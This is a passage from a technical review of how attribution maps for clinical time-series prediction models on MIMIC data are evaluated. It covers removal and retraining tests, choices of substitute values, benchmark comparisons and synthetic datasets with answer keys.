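Some of the variation in creatinine's rank is expected, because creatinine has to stand in for urea when a model has no urea value, and because the best and worst models differed in accuracy (0.828 against 0.775 on average). In this study, the rank depended on which other variables the developers included, so it isn't simply a fact about kidneys. Stenwig and colleagues had found earlier that models with similar AUROC can rank variables very differently, both across the population and for single patients, even when they all receive the same variables.

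### A logistic regression as a fixed point

A logistic regression is useful in these comparisons because its attributions on the log-odds scale are exact. Each is the variable's weight times its difference from the reference value, so numerical error in the regression's attributions can't explain a disagreement with the network's. If the two models' attributions agree for most patients, the network is probably doing little more than adding up the weighted variables. If they disagree for some patients and the network also predicts better for those patients, this suggests that the network has learned interactions or thresholds that the regression can't represent.

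The regression is not a standard of correctness for the network, however, and its own map may look odd. Suppose a developer carries a standardised creatinine of 2 forward over three hours. One regression has weights of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2 for the three hours, and another has 0.2 for each. Both add the same amount to the score whenever the three values are equal, which here is 1.2. The first regression's map shows +1.8, −1.0 and +0.4, and the second's shows +0.4 three times. Both maps are faithful to their models, but the first would lead a clinician to think that creatinine protected the patient for an hour. Adding up the three attributions from the one blood sample removes the difference, and would also make maps from two networks easier to compare.

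Comparisons between types of model should also keep the explanation method fixed. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagree about the same model. If a developer explains a neural network with integrated gradients and a tree-based model with SHAP, any difference in the attributions could come from the models or the methods.

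### Networks with random weights

A trained network can also be compared with one that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and computing the map again. The paper replaces all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer with the others unchanged. If the map barely changes, it cannot reveal much about what the network learned. For the linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights always changes the explanation.

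Integrated gradients passed the randomisation test in later work on images. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation fell close to zero once the last layer had random weights. The paper also notes that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so part of the change may be added noise. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the task and the data. When networks were trained to label only one of several objects combined in an image, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

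On hospital records, the test can be misleading in the other direction. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by its distance from the reference, and that distance is the same for a trained and a random network. Suppose the reference is the median, and lactate is 3 standard deviations from it, heart rate 0.5 and sodium 0.2. A trained network with average gradients of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 gives attributions of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.08. A random network with gradients of −0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives −0.60, 0.25 and 0.06. Ranked by size, both sets of attributions put lactate first, heart rate second and sodium third, although the random network has learned nothing about illness and gives lactate the opposite sign.

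The random network is therefore most useful as a lower limit for agreement. If two trained copies have a rank correlation of 0.6, and a trained and a random copy have 0.5, most of the agreement comes from the patient's values rather than from what the networks learned. The same comparison would help test Zhang and colleagues' claim. If an FG-LSTM with random weights also gives smoother maps than an ordinary LSTM with random weights, at least some of the smoothness comes from the architecture rather than from training.

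### Agreement over many patients

Besides rank correlation, the usual measure is top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked inputs that two maps have in common. If two maps each mark ten cells and share six, the overlap is 0.6. The overlap expected by chance is the share of all cells that each map marks, so when each map marks its top quarter of cells, an overlap of 0.25 is no better than chance.

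Attribution maps of clinical grids can look more similar than they are, because many cells are zero in every map. The median-patient reference gives every measurement indicator and time gap an attribution of zero for any network. With four variables over 48 hours, that applies to 384 of the 576 inputs. Ranking all 576 by absolute attribution gives two unrelated maps a rank correlation of about 0.95, because the 384 zeros come last in both. Without those cells, the correlation is about zero.

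Zhang and colleagues could have made a much stronger comparison with the models they had already trained. Their five copies of each network form ten pairs within each architecture and 25 across the two, and they could have correlated each pair's attribution maps for every one of the 4,733 test admissions. If, for example, the maps correlated at 0.70 among the FG-LSTM copies, 0.50 among the ordinary LSTM copies and 0.48 between the architectures, the difference between architectures would be hardly larger than the difference between ordinary LSTMs trained with different random seeds. But the ordinary LSTM's explanations would depend more on the seed than the FG-LSTM's, which would support the authors' preference for the FG-LSTM better than a smooth map does.

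Researchers who train several copies of a model often average their attributions instead of comparing them. *Intra-Session recurrence in intradialytic hypotension prediction*, a study of low blood pressure during dialysis, averaged both the predictions and the integrated gradients of five cross-validation models. The averaged attributions correctly explain the averaged prediction because integrated gradients is linear, but they can misrepresent what the data support. If three models have attributions of 0.10 for urea and zero for creatinine, and the other two have the reverse, the averages are 0.06 and 0.04, which match none of the five models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a paper on equally accurate biomedical models, therefore recommends checking whether the explanations cluster around a single pattern before summarising them as an average and spread.

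## Testing attributions by removing inputs

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what its own model used. Removing inputs tests this more directly than comparing maps from several models, which shows only how much the maps differ. If a map ranks the lactate at hour 36 first, replacing that lactate with an uninformative value should change the prediction a lot, while replacing a low-ranked heart rate should hardly change it. The test doesn't require knowing the correct attributions in advance, so it has become the usual way to compare explanation methods on hospital data. The results depend heavily on whether researchers remove the inputs together or one at a time, and on what they replace them with.

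### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction when the top-ranked inputs are gone, and sufficiency is the fall when only those inputs remain. PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical prediction models, averages both over five shares of the input, $B=\{1,5,10,20,50\}$ percent. Let $c$ be the outcome that the model predicts for the full record $x$, $p_c$ the probability it gives that outcome, and $x_q$ the $q$% of inputs with the highest attributions. Then

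$$\mathrm{COMP}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus x_q)\big],\qquad \mathrm{SUFF}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[p_c(x)-p_c(x_q)\big]$$

where $x\setminus x_q$ is the record without the top inputs. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In this invented example, the model gives a patient a risk of death of 0.80:

| Share of inputs | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average fall |
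|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the top inputs | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Risk with only the top inputs | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Both scores refer to the outcome with the higher predicted probability. The woman with pneumonia has a predicted risk of 0.41, so her predicted outcome is survival, with a probability of 0.59. When the predicted outcome is survival, the software reverses the signs of the attributions, so the inputs that lowered her risk rank at the top and her lactate of 3.9 ranks near the bottom. A mortality model predicts survival for most patients, so the average score mainly measures how well a method identifies the inputs that support a prediction of survival.

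Many of those patients also contribute almost nothing to the score. If a patient has ordinary values and a risk of 0.02, replacing any number of those values with typical ones leaves the risk at about 0.02, however good the ranking is. The comparison between methods therefore depends on the minority of patients with unusual records. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) raises the question of how outcome type affects removal tests on time series in general.

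PyHealth also ranks each kind of input separately. At the 10% level it removes the top tenth of the diagnosis codes and the top tenth of the laboratory values, rather than the top tenth of all inputs combined. A map that attributes far too much to diagnoses and too little to laboratory values can therefore score as well as a correct one, as long as the order within each kind is right.

### A benchmark on MIMIC-IV

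Fan and colleagues used these two scores in their 2026 benchmark, released through PyHealth. The three tasks were predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. For each task they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a transformer, and a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, giving nine model-task pairs. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples with six methods and a random ranking.

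Three of the methods are new here. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on altered copies of a record. GIM, which comes from work on language models, changes how gradients pass through a transformer's attention. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and combines the results across layers, so it works only on the six pairs with attention.

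To decide which of two methods was better on a pair, the researchers multiplied comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency (0.38 × 0.80 = 0.30 in the example above).

| Method | Pairs in which integrated gradients beat it | Pairs in which it beat random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| SHAP | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| GIM | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
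| LIME | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Random ranking | 9 of 9 | |

Integrated gradients did well, but the counts support some of these comparisons better than others. Nine wins out of nine would happen by luck about once in 500 times if the two methods were equally good. Gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients four times out of six, and a record at least that good would happen by luck about one time in three. The pairs are not independent, because all the data come from one hospital and each task supplied three pairs. The counts also don't measure the size of each win, and Fan and colleagues note that integrated gradients was close to the leader whenever it did not come first.

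The test is poorly suited to some pairs of model and task. On length of stay, the transformer was right 24% of the time, against 58–59% for the other two models, and the researchers suspect that this explains why gradient-weighted attention did badly on that task. On ketoacidosis, all three models were right more than 99.5% of the time, yet none had an F1 score above 0.17. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the cases without many false alarms. The models almost never predicted ketoacidosis, so the test nearly always examined attributions for predictions that a patient would not develop it.

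The methods differ more clearly in speed. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which needs 50 gradient calculations for each explanation. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which suggests 40 to 50 hours. Adding an attention layer to StageNet hardly changed its accuracy, so they recommend adding one to allow the use of gradient-weighted attention. This is reasonable advice for a hospital that needs an explanation for every patient, but a hospital that explains only a few dozen alerts a day would save little time.

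### When effects cancel

Jang and colleagues measured the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients on MIMIC-III and got 0.001, with a standard error of 0.006, so removing the top fifth of the inputs had no detectable effect on the prediction. This result differs from the PyHealth benchmark's partly because the two tests rank inputs differently. PyHealth removes the inputs with the highest signed attributions, which all support the predicted outcome. Jang and colleagues ranked inputs by the absolute size of their attributions, so their test removed inputs that raised the prediction together with inputs that lowered it.

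Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.5, with a high lactate adding 0.3 and a good urine output subtracting 0.3. Removing both at once leaves the risk at 0.5. Removing them one at a time, lactate first, lowers the risk to 0.2 and then raises it back to 0.5, a total movement of 0.6. In the all-at-once test, a method that picked two inputs worth 0.05 each, both in the same direction, would score 0.10, while a method that found the two most influential inputs in the record would score 0.

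Cumulative prediction difference adds up the movements one removal at a time. Let $x_k^{\uparrow}$ be the record after removing the $k$ inputs with the largest absolute attributions, and let $F$ be the list of probabilities for all outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\rVert_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all outcomes. In a model with two outcomes, the probability of survival falls by as much as the probability of death rises, so each change counts twice and the patient above would score 1.2.

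Jang and colleagues compared 14 methods on a GRU that predicts death, replacing each removed value with zero. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn which parts of a record to mask and give each input an unsigned importance. TIMING, Jang and colleagues' own variant of integrated gradients, keeps random segments of the record at their real values along the path. Here "predictions kept" is the share of patients whose predicted outcome stays the same after the removal, so lower is better.

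| Method | Cumulative prediction difference (K = 50) | Predictions kept, top 20% removed | Comprehensiveness, top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.327 | 0.975 | 0.006 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.932 | 0.234 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.921 | 0.127 |

The ranking of methods depends almost entirely on the measure. Extrmask and ContraLSP lead on both of the older measures, but ContraLSP is close to the bottom on the new one. Jang and colleagues show that the older measures reward attributions that agree in sign. When they ranked the same integrated gradients attributions by signed value instead of by size and removed the top 10%, the share of predictions left unchanged fell from 0.974 to 0.855, better than Extrmask's 0.930 (lower is better). On cumulative prediction difference, the signed order did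 worse than the order by size (0.248 against 0.342).

Another test removed the lowest-ranked inputs, which should not change the prediction. With Extrmask and ContraLSP, the prediction changed considerably, because these methods tend to give zero importance to inputs that count against the predicted outcome. That omission may be acceptable to a doctor who wants to know only what is raising a patient's risk, but a developer looking for everything the model uses would miss the inputs that lower the predicted risk.

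Integrated gradients and TIMING differ by 0.024, and each score has a standard error of 0.021, so the two methods are closer than they look in the table. Because every movement counts twice, a score of 0.342 means that the risk of death moved by a total of about 0.17 over 50 removals, or roughly a third of a percentage point per removal. TIMING also scored higher than integrated gradients on a transformer (0.109 against 0.103) and on a convolutional network (1.173 against 0.925). Integrated gradients scored nine times higher on the convolutional network than on the transformer, so the score is useful for ranking methods on one model but not for comparing how faithful the maps are across models.

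Jang and colleagues mention that when the sizes of the changes in prediction are added up, a method can inflate its score by alternating between inputs that raise the prediction and inputs that lower it. Suppose a patient has log-odds of 0, a risk of 0.50, and four inputs that contribute +4, +4, −4 and −4 to the log-odds. Removing them in alternating order moves the risk between 0.50 and 0.02 four times, for a total movement of 1.93. Removing both positive inputs first gives a total of only 1.00, because the second and third removals barely change a risk that is already near zero. The four inputs are equally important, so the difference comes only from the order. Jang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to rank inputs by the absolute size of their attributions and not to use the signs to arrange the order.

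Kim and colleagues add that the score ignores the order within the top 50. If three inputs have separate effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, any order of removal gives a total of 0.6. Their alternative averages the running total over the removals, which gives 0.37 when the largest effect comes first and 0.23 when it comes last. They also measured how well the size of an attribution correlates with the size of the change when that input is removed. In their test on explaining hourly changes in risk, the correlation was 0.17 for integrated gradients and 0.40 for SWING, their method that uses the patient's previous hours as the reference. Both correlations are low, so in this test a cell with twice the attribution of another will often not have twice the effect.

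### What takes the place of a removed input

Researchers remove an input by replacing it with a substitute that they choose. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on MIMIC-III by keeping the SWING attributions fixed and changing only the substitute. Their out-of-distribution score is the error of a generative model on the altered records, so a high score means the substitute is unlike the values that model predicts.

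| Substitute | Cumulative prediction difference (× 1,000) | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Last value carried forward | 12.98 | 0.093 |

With the same model and ranking, replacing inputs with zeros moved the prediction more than twice as far as replacing them with carried-forward values. Kim and colleagues conclude that zeros exaggerate the differences because the model reacts to an implausible record, and they use carried-forward values from then on. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) also warned earlier that a zero in a time series may itself look like an anomaly.

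But a carried-forward value also removes less information, because it is often almost the same as the original, so the record stays realistic and the prediction barely moves. Both causes probably contribute to the drop from 28.12 to 12.98, but the table can't separate them. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off for images. None of the existing substitutes they tested both removed the information and kept the image similar to the training data.

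The value used to replace removed inputs can also change which method ranks first. Jang and colleagues ran their MIMIC-III comparison with 10% of the inputs removed, replacing them first with zeros and then with averages.

| Method | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.597 | 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.549 | 0.243 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.522 | 0.250 |
| Extrmask | 0.305 | 0.154 |

When averages replace the removed inputs, TIMING's lead over gradient SHAP disappears, and integrated gradients falls slightly behind both, though by much less than the standard error of 0.015. The gap between these three methods and Extrmask remains. TIMING's advantage also depends on the data. On simulated boiler sensors, again with averages as the substitute, TIMING scored 1.259 and integrated gradients scored 0.759.

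A linear model shows why the substitute matters. Let the score be 0.2 × lactate − 0.5 × pressure + 0.8 × creatinine, with all three inputs standardised. The last three columns give the size of the change in the score when a test replaces an input's latest value with zero or with the previous value, or adds one standard deviation to it as noise.

| Input | Latest value | Previous value | Zero | Previous value carried forward | Noise |
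|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Pressure | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Creatinine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Lactate matters most when removed inputs are replaced with zeros, pressure when they are replaced with carried-forward values, and creatinine when they are replaced with noise. Each column exactly matches the attributions from one method. The zeros column matches integrated gradients with a reference of zero, the carried-forward column matches integrated gradients with the previous hour as the reference, and the noise column matches plain gradients. Each method therefore gets a perfect score on the test it matches and a worse score on the other two.

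Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the attribution methods that score best depend on what replaces the removed inputs. When the inputs are replaced with zero, integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion are among the methods that achieve the best possible score. When uniform noise is added to the inputs instead, plain gradients achieve it. The ranking also changed with the replacement in their comparison of more than 15 methods on an image network, which used over 2,000 images.

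The proofs cover linear models and the experiments used images, so extending this result to hospital benchmarks is an inference. The conditions for the same bias do exist there, because by default PyHealth starts integrated gradients from values near zero and its removal test replaces laboratory values with zero. Fan and colleagues name no other substitute, so their benchmark probably gave integrated gradients an advantage over methods that represent missing values differently. Gradient-weighted attention has no reference, so its four wins out of six came without this advantage and may understate how good it is. Integrated gradients also started from zero in Jang and colleagues' comparison. On MIMIC-III it beat gradient SHAP only when removed values were replaced with zero, but on recordings of physical activity it also stayed ahead when they were replaced with averages (0.448 against 0.421).

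The results with carried-forward values fit the same explanation. In Kim and colleagues' test, integrated gradients (13.4) scored below WinIT, Extrmask (16.7) and TimeX (17.0), which trains a second model to imitate the one being explained. Jang and colleagues, who replaced removed inputs with zeros, had found integrated gradients far ahead of all three. The two tests also differed in the network, the outcome and whether the attributions explained a prediction or a change in it, so the substitute may not fully explain the difference. Running one model with every combination of reference and substitute would settle the question. If integrated gradients beats the other methods only when the two match, its score reflects the match more than the quality of its attributions.

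When integrated gradients and the removal test use the same value as reference and substitute, the test can't show that the method has missed an important input equal to that value. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) proves that an input that already equals the substitute can't affect a removal score, however important it is. For example, if the reference and substitute are both a typical creatinine value, integrated gradients gives a patient's typical creatinine zero attribution even if the model uses it to lower the risk. The removal test doesn't reveal the error because it replaces the creatinine with the same value.

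A hospital record, unlike an image, also shows which measurements were taken, so replacing the woman's lactate of 3.9 with a typical 1.5 doesn't remove the test. If the measurement indicator still equals 1, the altered record describes a patient whose doctor was worried enough to order a lactate and got a reassuring result. Her predicted risk might be 0.41 with the real value, 0.33 with the normal result and 0.36 with no test, so the apparent effect of the lactate would be 0.08 or 0.05 depending on whether the value or the whole test is removed. For models that receive measurement times, PyHealth changes the values and leaves the times in place, so the test stays in the record.

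Carried-forward data also make it hard to remove a measurement by replacing a single cell. The woman's creatinine of 1.5 fills the hourly columns from hour 36 to hour 47. Replacing the cell at hour 40 with the value from hour 39 puts back the same 1.5, and replacing the cell at hour 36 leaves eleven copies. A more meaningful test would delete the blood sample from the original record and repeat all the preparation, including filling the gaps and recomputing the indicators and the time since the last measurement. The altered record would then be one the hospital could have produced if nobody had taken the sample.

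Unrealistic records affect sufficiency more than comprehensiveness, because sufficiency replaces 99% of the inputs at its lowest level. Picard and colleagues studied a similar score for images, called insertion, which starts from an image made entirely of the substitute and adds the top-ranked pixels first. Its ranking of methods was much more stable across substitutes than the ranking from deletion, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. They think methods score well mainly by making the image resemble the training data in a few steps. A method could similarly score well on hospital records by restoring whole, plausible stretches of vital signs, whether or not the model relied on them.

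### Removing inputs and training again

If altered records are unlike the training data, one remedy is to train a new model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher ranks each patient's inputs with the attribution method, in both the training and test data, and replaces the top 10%, for example, with an uninformative value. The researcher then trains a new network on the altered training data, measures its accuracy on the altered test data, and repeats the procedure with 20%, 30% and so on. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the ranking, because the new network has seen the substitute values in training and a fall must come from lost information.

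Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, applied this test to hospital records four years before the PyHealth benchmark. They predicted death from the first 24 hours of 43,005 ICU stays, using 164 variables, and replaced removed values with the variable's training mean. They trained five kinds of network and compared 11 explanation methods with a random ranking at ten levels of removal, from 10% to 100%. This requires around 500 retrained networks even if each is trained only once, and the original ROAR paper trained each one five times.

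The table gives the area under the curve of AUROC against the share of inputs removed, which is roughly the average AUROC over all removal levels. Lower values are better. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides filters along the time axis, and IMV-LSTM is an LSTM that produces its own importance scores.

| Ranking | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with all inputs | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.955 |
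| Random | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| Feature ablation | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| ArchDetect | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |

ArchDetect came first on all five networks, including the one to which gradient methods did not apply. It starts from a reference record, switches one input to the patient's value, divides the change in the prediction by the change in the input, and squares the result. Feature ablation, which came second, instead starts from the patient's record and replaces one input. Integrated gradients clearly beat the random ranking only on the IMV-LSTM.

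The comparison was not quite even, because ArchDetect used a reference of zero while integrated gradients used a reference of random numbers between 0 and 1. The factor $x_i-x'_i$ then contains random noise, so an input can receive a large attribution because of the random number drawn for its reference. Random references can't be the whole explanation, since feature ablation also used them and did far better than integrated gradients. Occlusion, a close relative of feature ablation, did no better than chance. Meng and colleagues' sampled estimate of Shapley values also did no better than random ranking, whereas SHAP beat random ranking in all nine pairs in Fan and colleagues' later benchmark.

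*GANMEX* (2020) points out that with retraining, the score comes from a series of new networks, so it indicates which inputs matter in the dataset more than which inputs the original network used. Suppose a mortality model relies on the monitor alarm limits that nurses set, and a faithful map ranks them first. A network retrained without the alarm limits can learn the same information from the blood pressures, so its accuracy hardly falls. The map would then get a poor score even though it correctly showed the original model's reliance on alarm limits, which is what a developer most needs to find.

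Redundant inputs weaken the test in the same way. The 2018 paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is removed. The random rankings in the table above show how redundant hospital data is. Their average AUROC stayed above 0.90, even though the average includes levels at which most of the record was missing. Meng and colleagues filled gaps forwards and backwards, so a single blood test could supply up to 24 cells, and a retrained network needs only one of them. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) proposes a recursive version that removes a tenth of the inputs, retrains the network and recomputes the attributions before removing the next tenth. If the network has switched from using creatinine to using urea, the new attributions rank urea high and the next round removes it. But the score then comes from a sequence of networks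 even further from the original.

The pattern of removed cells can also reveal the network's original prediction. For example, a map might rank lactate first for patients predicted to die and urine output first for those predicted to survive. Removal then sets lactate to exactly the training mean in the first group and urine output to exactly the mean in the second. Real measurements rarely equal the mean to several decimal places, so the retrained network can detect which variable was removed and recover the original prediction without the removed values. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem, known as class information leakage, which keeps accuracy high and makes an informative map look worse than it is. A variant called ROAD (remove and debias) hides the pattern by filling each removed pixel with a noisy interpolation. In a clinical grid, the interpolation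 could use only neighbouring hours of the same variable.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a better score does not always mean a better map. They blurred attribution maps for images, or replaced each cell with the largest value in its neighbourhood. Neither operation uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the largest value improved it in 74. With ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76.

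The reason seems to be the shape of the removed region. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks were still right 71% of the time when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% of the time when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. When the removed pixels are scattered, enough of their neighbours remain to reconstruct the picture, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird. Song and colleagues also construct a case with two inputs, only one of which determines the outcome. Replacing an informative map with one that always marks that input for removal gives the best possible score, even though the new map is the same for every model.

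In a hospital record, the equivalent of a rectangle is a run of hours for one variable, and removing it can remove a blood result together with all its carried-forward copies. A method whose maps are smooth over time will remove such runs more often than a method with jagged maps, and may score better for that reason alone. Benchmarks could check for this with little extra work by adding a second random ranking that removes whole rows, or long stretches of rows, instead of single cells. If an explanation method beats scattered random cells but not random rows, the result shows only that hospital data are repetitive.

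## Checking attributions against known answers and clinicians' judgement

A removal test must replace each removed input with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating synthetic data in which they know the important points, then checking whether an attribution map highlights them. They can also ask clinicians whether the highlighted results make sense. Both checks compare the map with what people expect the network to use, which may differ from what it actually uses.

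### Synthetic series with an answer key

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduced two artificial datasets, Switch-Feature and State, that papers on explaining time series often use. A Switch-Feature series has three variables and 100 time steps. At each step a hidden state, here called A, B or C, sets the average of every variable and picks the one variable that determines the label's probability. If that variable has the value $x$, the label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

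| Hidden state | Average of variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable that sets the label | Chance of label 1 at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| B | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 2 | 0.27 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.69 |

Values vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 0.32. At each step, the state has a 95% chance of staying the same, so each state lasts about 20 steps on average. Jang and colleagues generated 1,000 series, trained a GRU on 800 of them and explained its predictions for the other 200. The answer key marks the variable that sets the label at each step, so one cell in three is marked. The State dataset is similar, with 200 steps and two hidden states. The second variable sets the label in one state and the third variable sets it in the other.

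Two scores compare a map with the answer key. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are correct, and recall is the share of correct cells that the map highlights. Because attributions are continuous, researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, count a cell as highlighted if it reaches a threshold, and average each score over all thresholds. *TimeSAE* (2026) still uses these scores. Jang and colleagues report them for Switch-Feature next to cumulative prediction difference, their removal score:

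| Method | Precision | Recall | Cumulative prediction difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.196 |
| TIMING | 0.926 | 0.434 | 0.208 |
| Extrmask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 |
| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.158 |
| Dynamask | 0.362 | 0.754 | 0.069 |

ContraLSP matches the answer key better than integrated gradients, but removing the inputs that integrated gradients ranks highest changes the prediction more. Both results can be true because the answer key records how the labels were generated, which can differ from what the network learned. The label-setting variable is almost always positive in states A and C, making 1 the likelier label, and almost always negative in state B. A network that recognises the state can therefore pick the likelier label nearly every time without using the exact value of the label-setting variable. It can recognise the state partly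 from the other two variables and, because states last, from earlier steps. A faithful map of such a network gives attributions to those variables and earlier steps, and the answer key counts these attributions as errors.

A map can also score well without reflecting the network. In every state, the label-setting variable has the average furthest from zero. By a rough calculation, a map that marks the largest value at each step would be right about four times out of five. This design favours integrated gradients, which multiplies each gradient by the distance from the reference, here zero. The State dataset may be even easier. If its generator follows the transition probabilities that Jang and colleagues print, the third variable sets the label at about 90% of steps, and a map that always marks it has a precision of about 0.9.

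### What the recall score rewards

A correct cell with a rescaled attribution of $m$ counts as highlighted at every threshold up to $m$. Averaging over thresholds therefore gives the mean rescaled attribution of the correct cells, where $A$ is the set of those cells:

$$\text{recall score}=\int_0^1\frac{|\{i\in A: m_i\ge\tau\}|}{|A|}\,d\tau=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}m_i$$

The recall score depends on the relative sizes of the attributions as well as on which cells are marked, so a score of 0.433 does not mean that integrated gradients missed 57% of the correct cells. If the three correct cells have attributions of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06 and all other cells have zero, the map marks exactly the right cells, but the rescaled values are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the recall score is 0.53. A method that gave all three cells a value of 1 would score 1.

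An experiment by Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, shows how far this can go. Instead of training a network, they wrote a model whose output is the sum of the squares of a few chosen cells in a grid of 50 variables and 50 steps. Nobody has to guess what this model uses. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives each chosen cell

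$$x\int_0^1 2\alpha x\,d\alpha=x^2$$

which is exactly its term in the sum, and gives every other cell zero. Its precision was 0.99, but its recall score was only 0.14, against 0.58 for their own method, Dynamask. One version of the test had about 130 chosen cells with normally distributed values, and the average square of 130 such values is about a seventh of the largest. So 0.14 is roughly what the exact answer scores. Dynamask does better because it pushes its scores towards 0 or 1. That suits a user who wants a list of relevant inputs, but it hides how much each one contributes.

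The scores also vary widely between papers. On State, Crabbé and van der Schaar report a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.78 for integrated gradients, while *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024), the paper that introduced ContraLSP, reports 0.93 and 0.34. A likely reason is how the attributions were rescaled. Crabbé and van der Schaar set the lowest attribution to 0 and the highest to 1. If they applied this to signed attributions of −0.30, 0, 0.05 and 0.20, the cell with no influence would be rescaled to 0.6 and count as important. This would fit their finding that integrated gradients marked 87% of the inputs as important when only a third were. Taking absolute values first would put that cell at 0, which raises precision and lowers recall.

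Dynamask's precision on State was 0.88 in its own paper, 0.36 in the ContraLSP paper and 0.34 in Jang and colleagues' tests. Part of this spread may come from technical choices, such as how the software breaks ties. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) found that this choice strongly affects the ranking of methods when many cells have nearly the same score, as they do in Dynamask's masks.

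The definition of a correct attribution has also changed. In Tonekaboni and colleagues' original version, a cell was correct only at the step where the hidden state changed. By that definition, integrated gradients was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.545 on Switch-Feature and 0.565 on State, against 0.720 and 0.798 for their own method, FIT. FIT scores each new observation by how much of the latest change in the prediction it accounts for. Gradient methods found the right variable but kept highlighting it for as long as the state lasted. This is a mistake if the user wants to know why the prediction has just changed, but not if they want to know what the current prediction depends on.

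### When the answer key and the removal test disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared the two checks directly in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They hid one pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random place in 150 steps of noise. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. They applied integrated gradients, plain gradients and occlusion to two kinds of network and averaged the results.

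The attributions scored better against the answer key for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, but they scored better on the removal test for the other class in six of eight. The correlation between the two scores across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A good removal score is therefore weak evidence that a method has located the pattern, and a method that has located it may still score poorly on removal.

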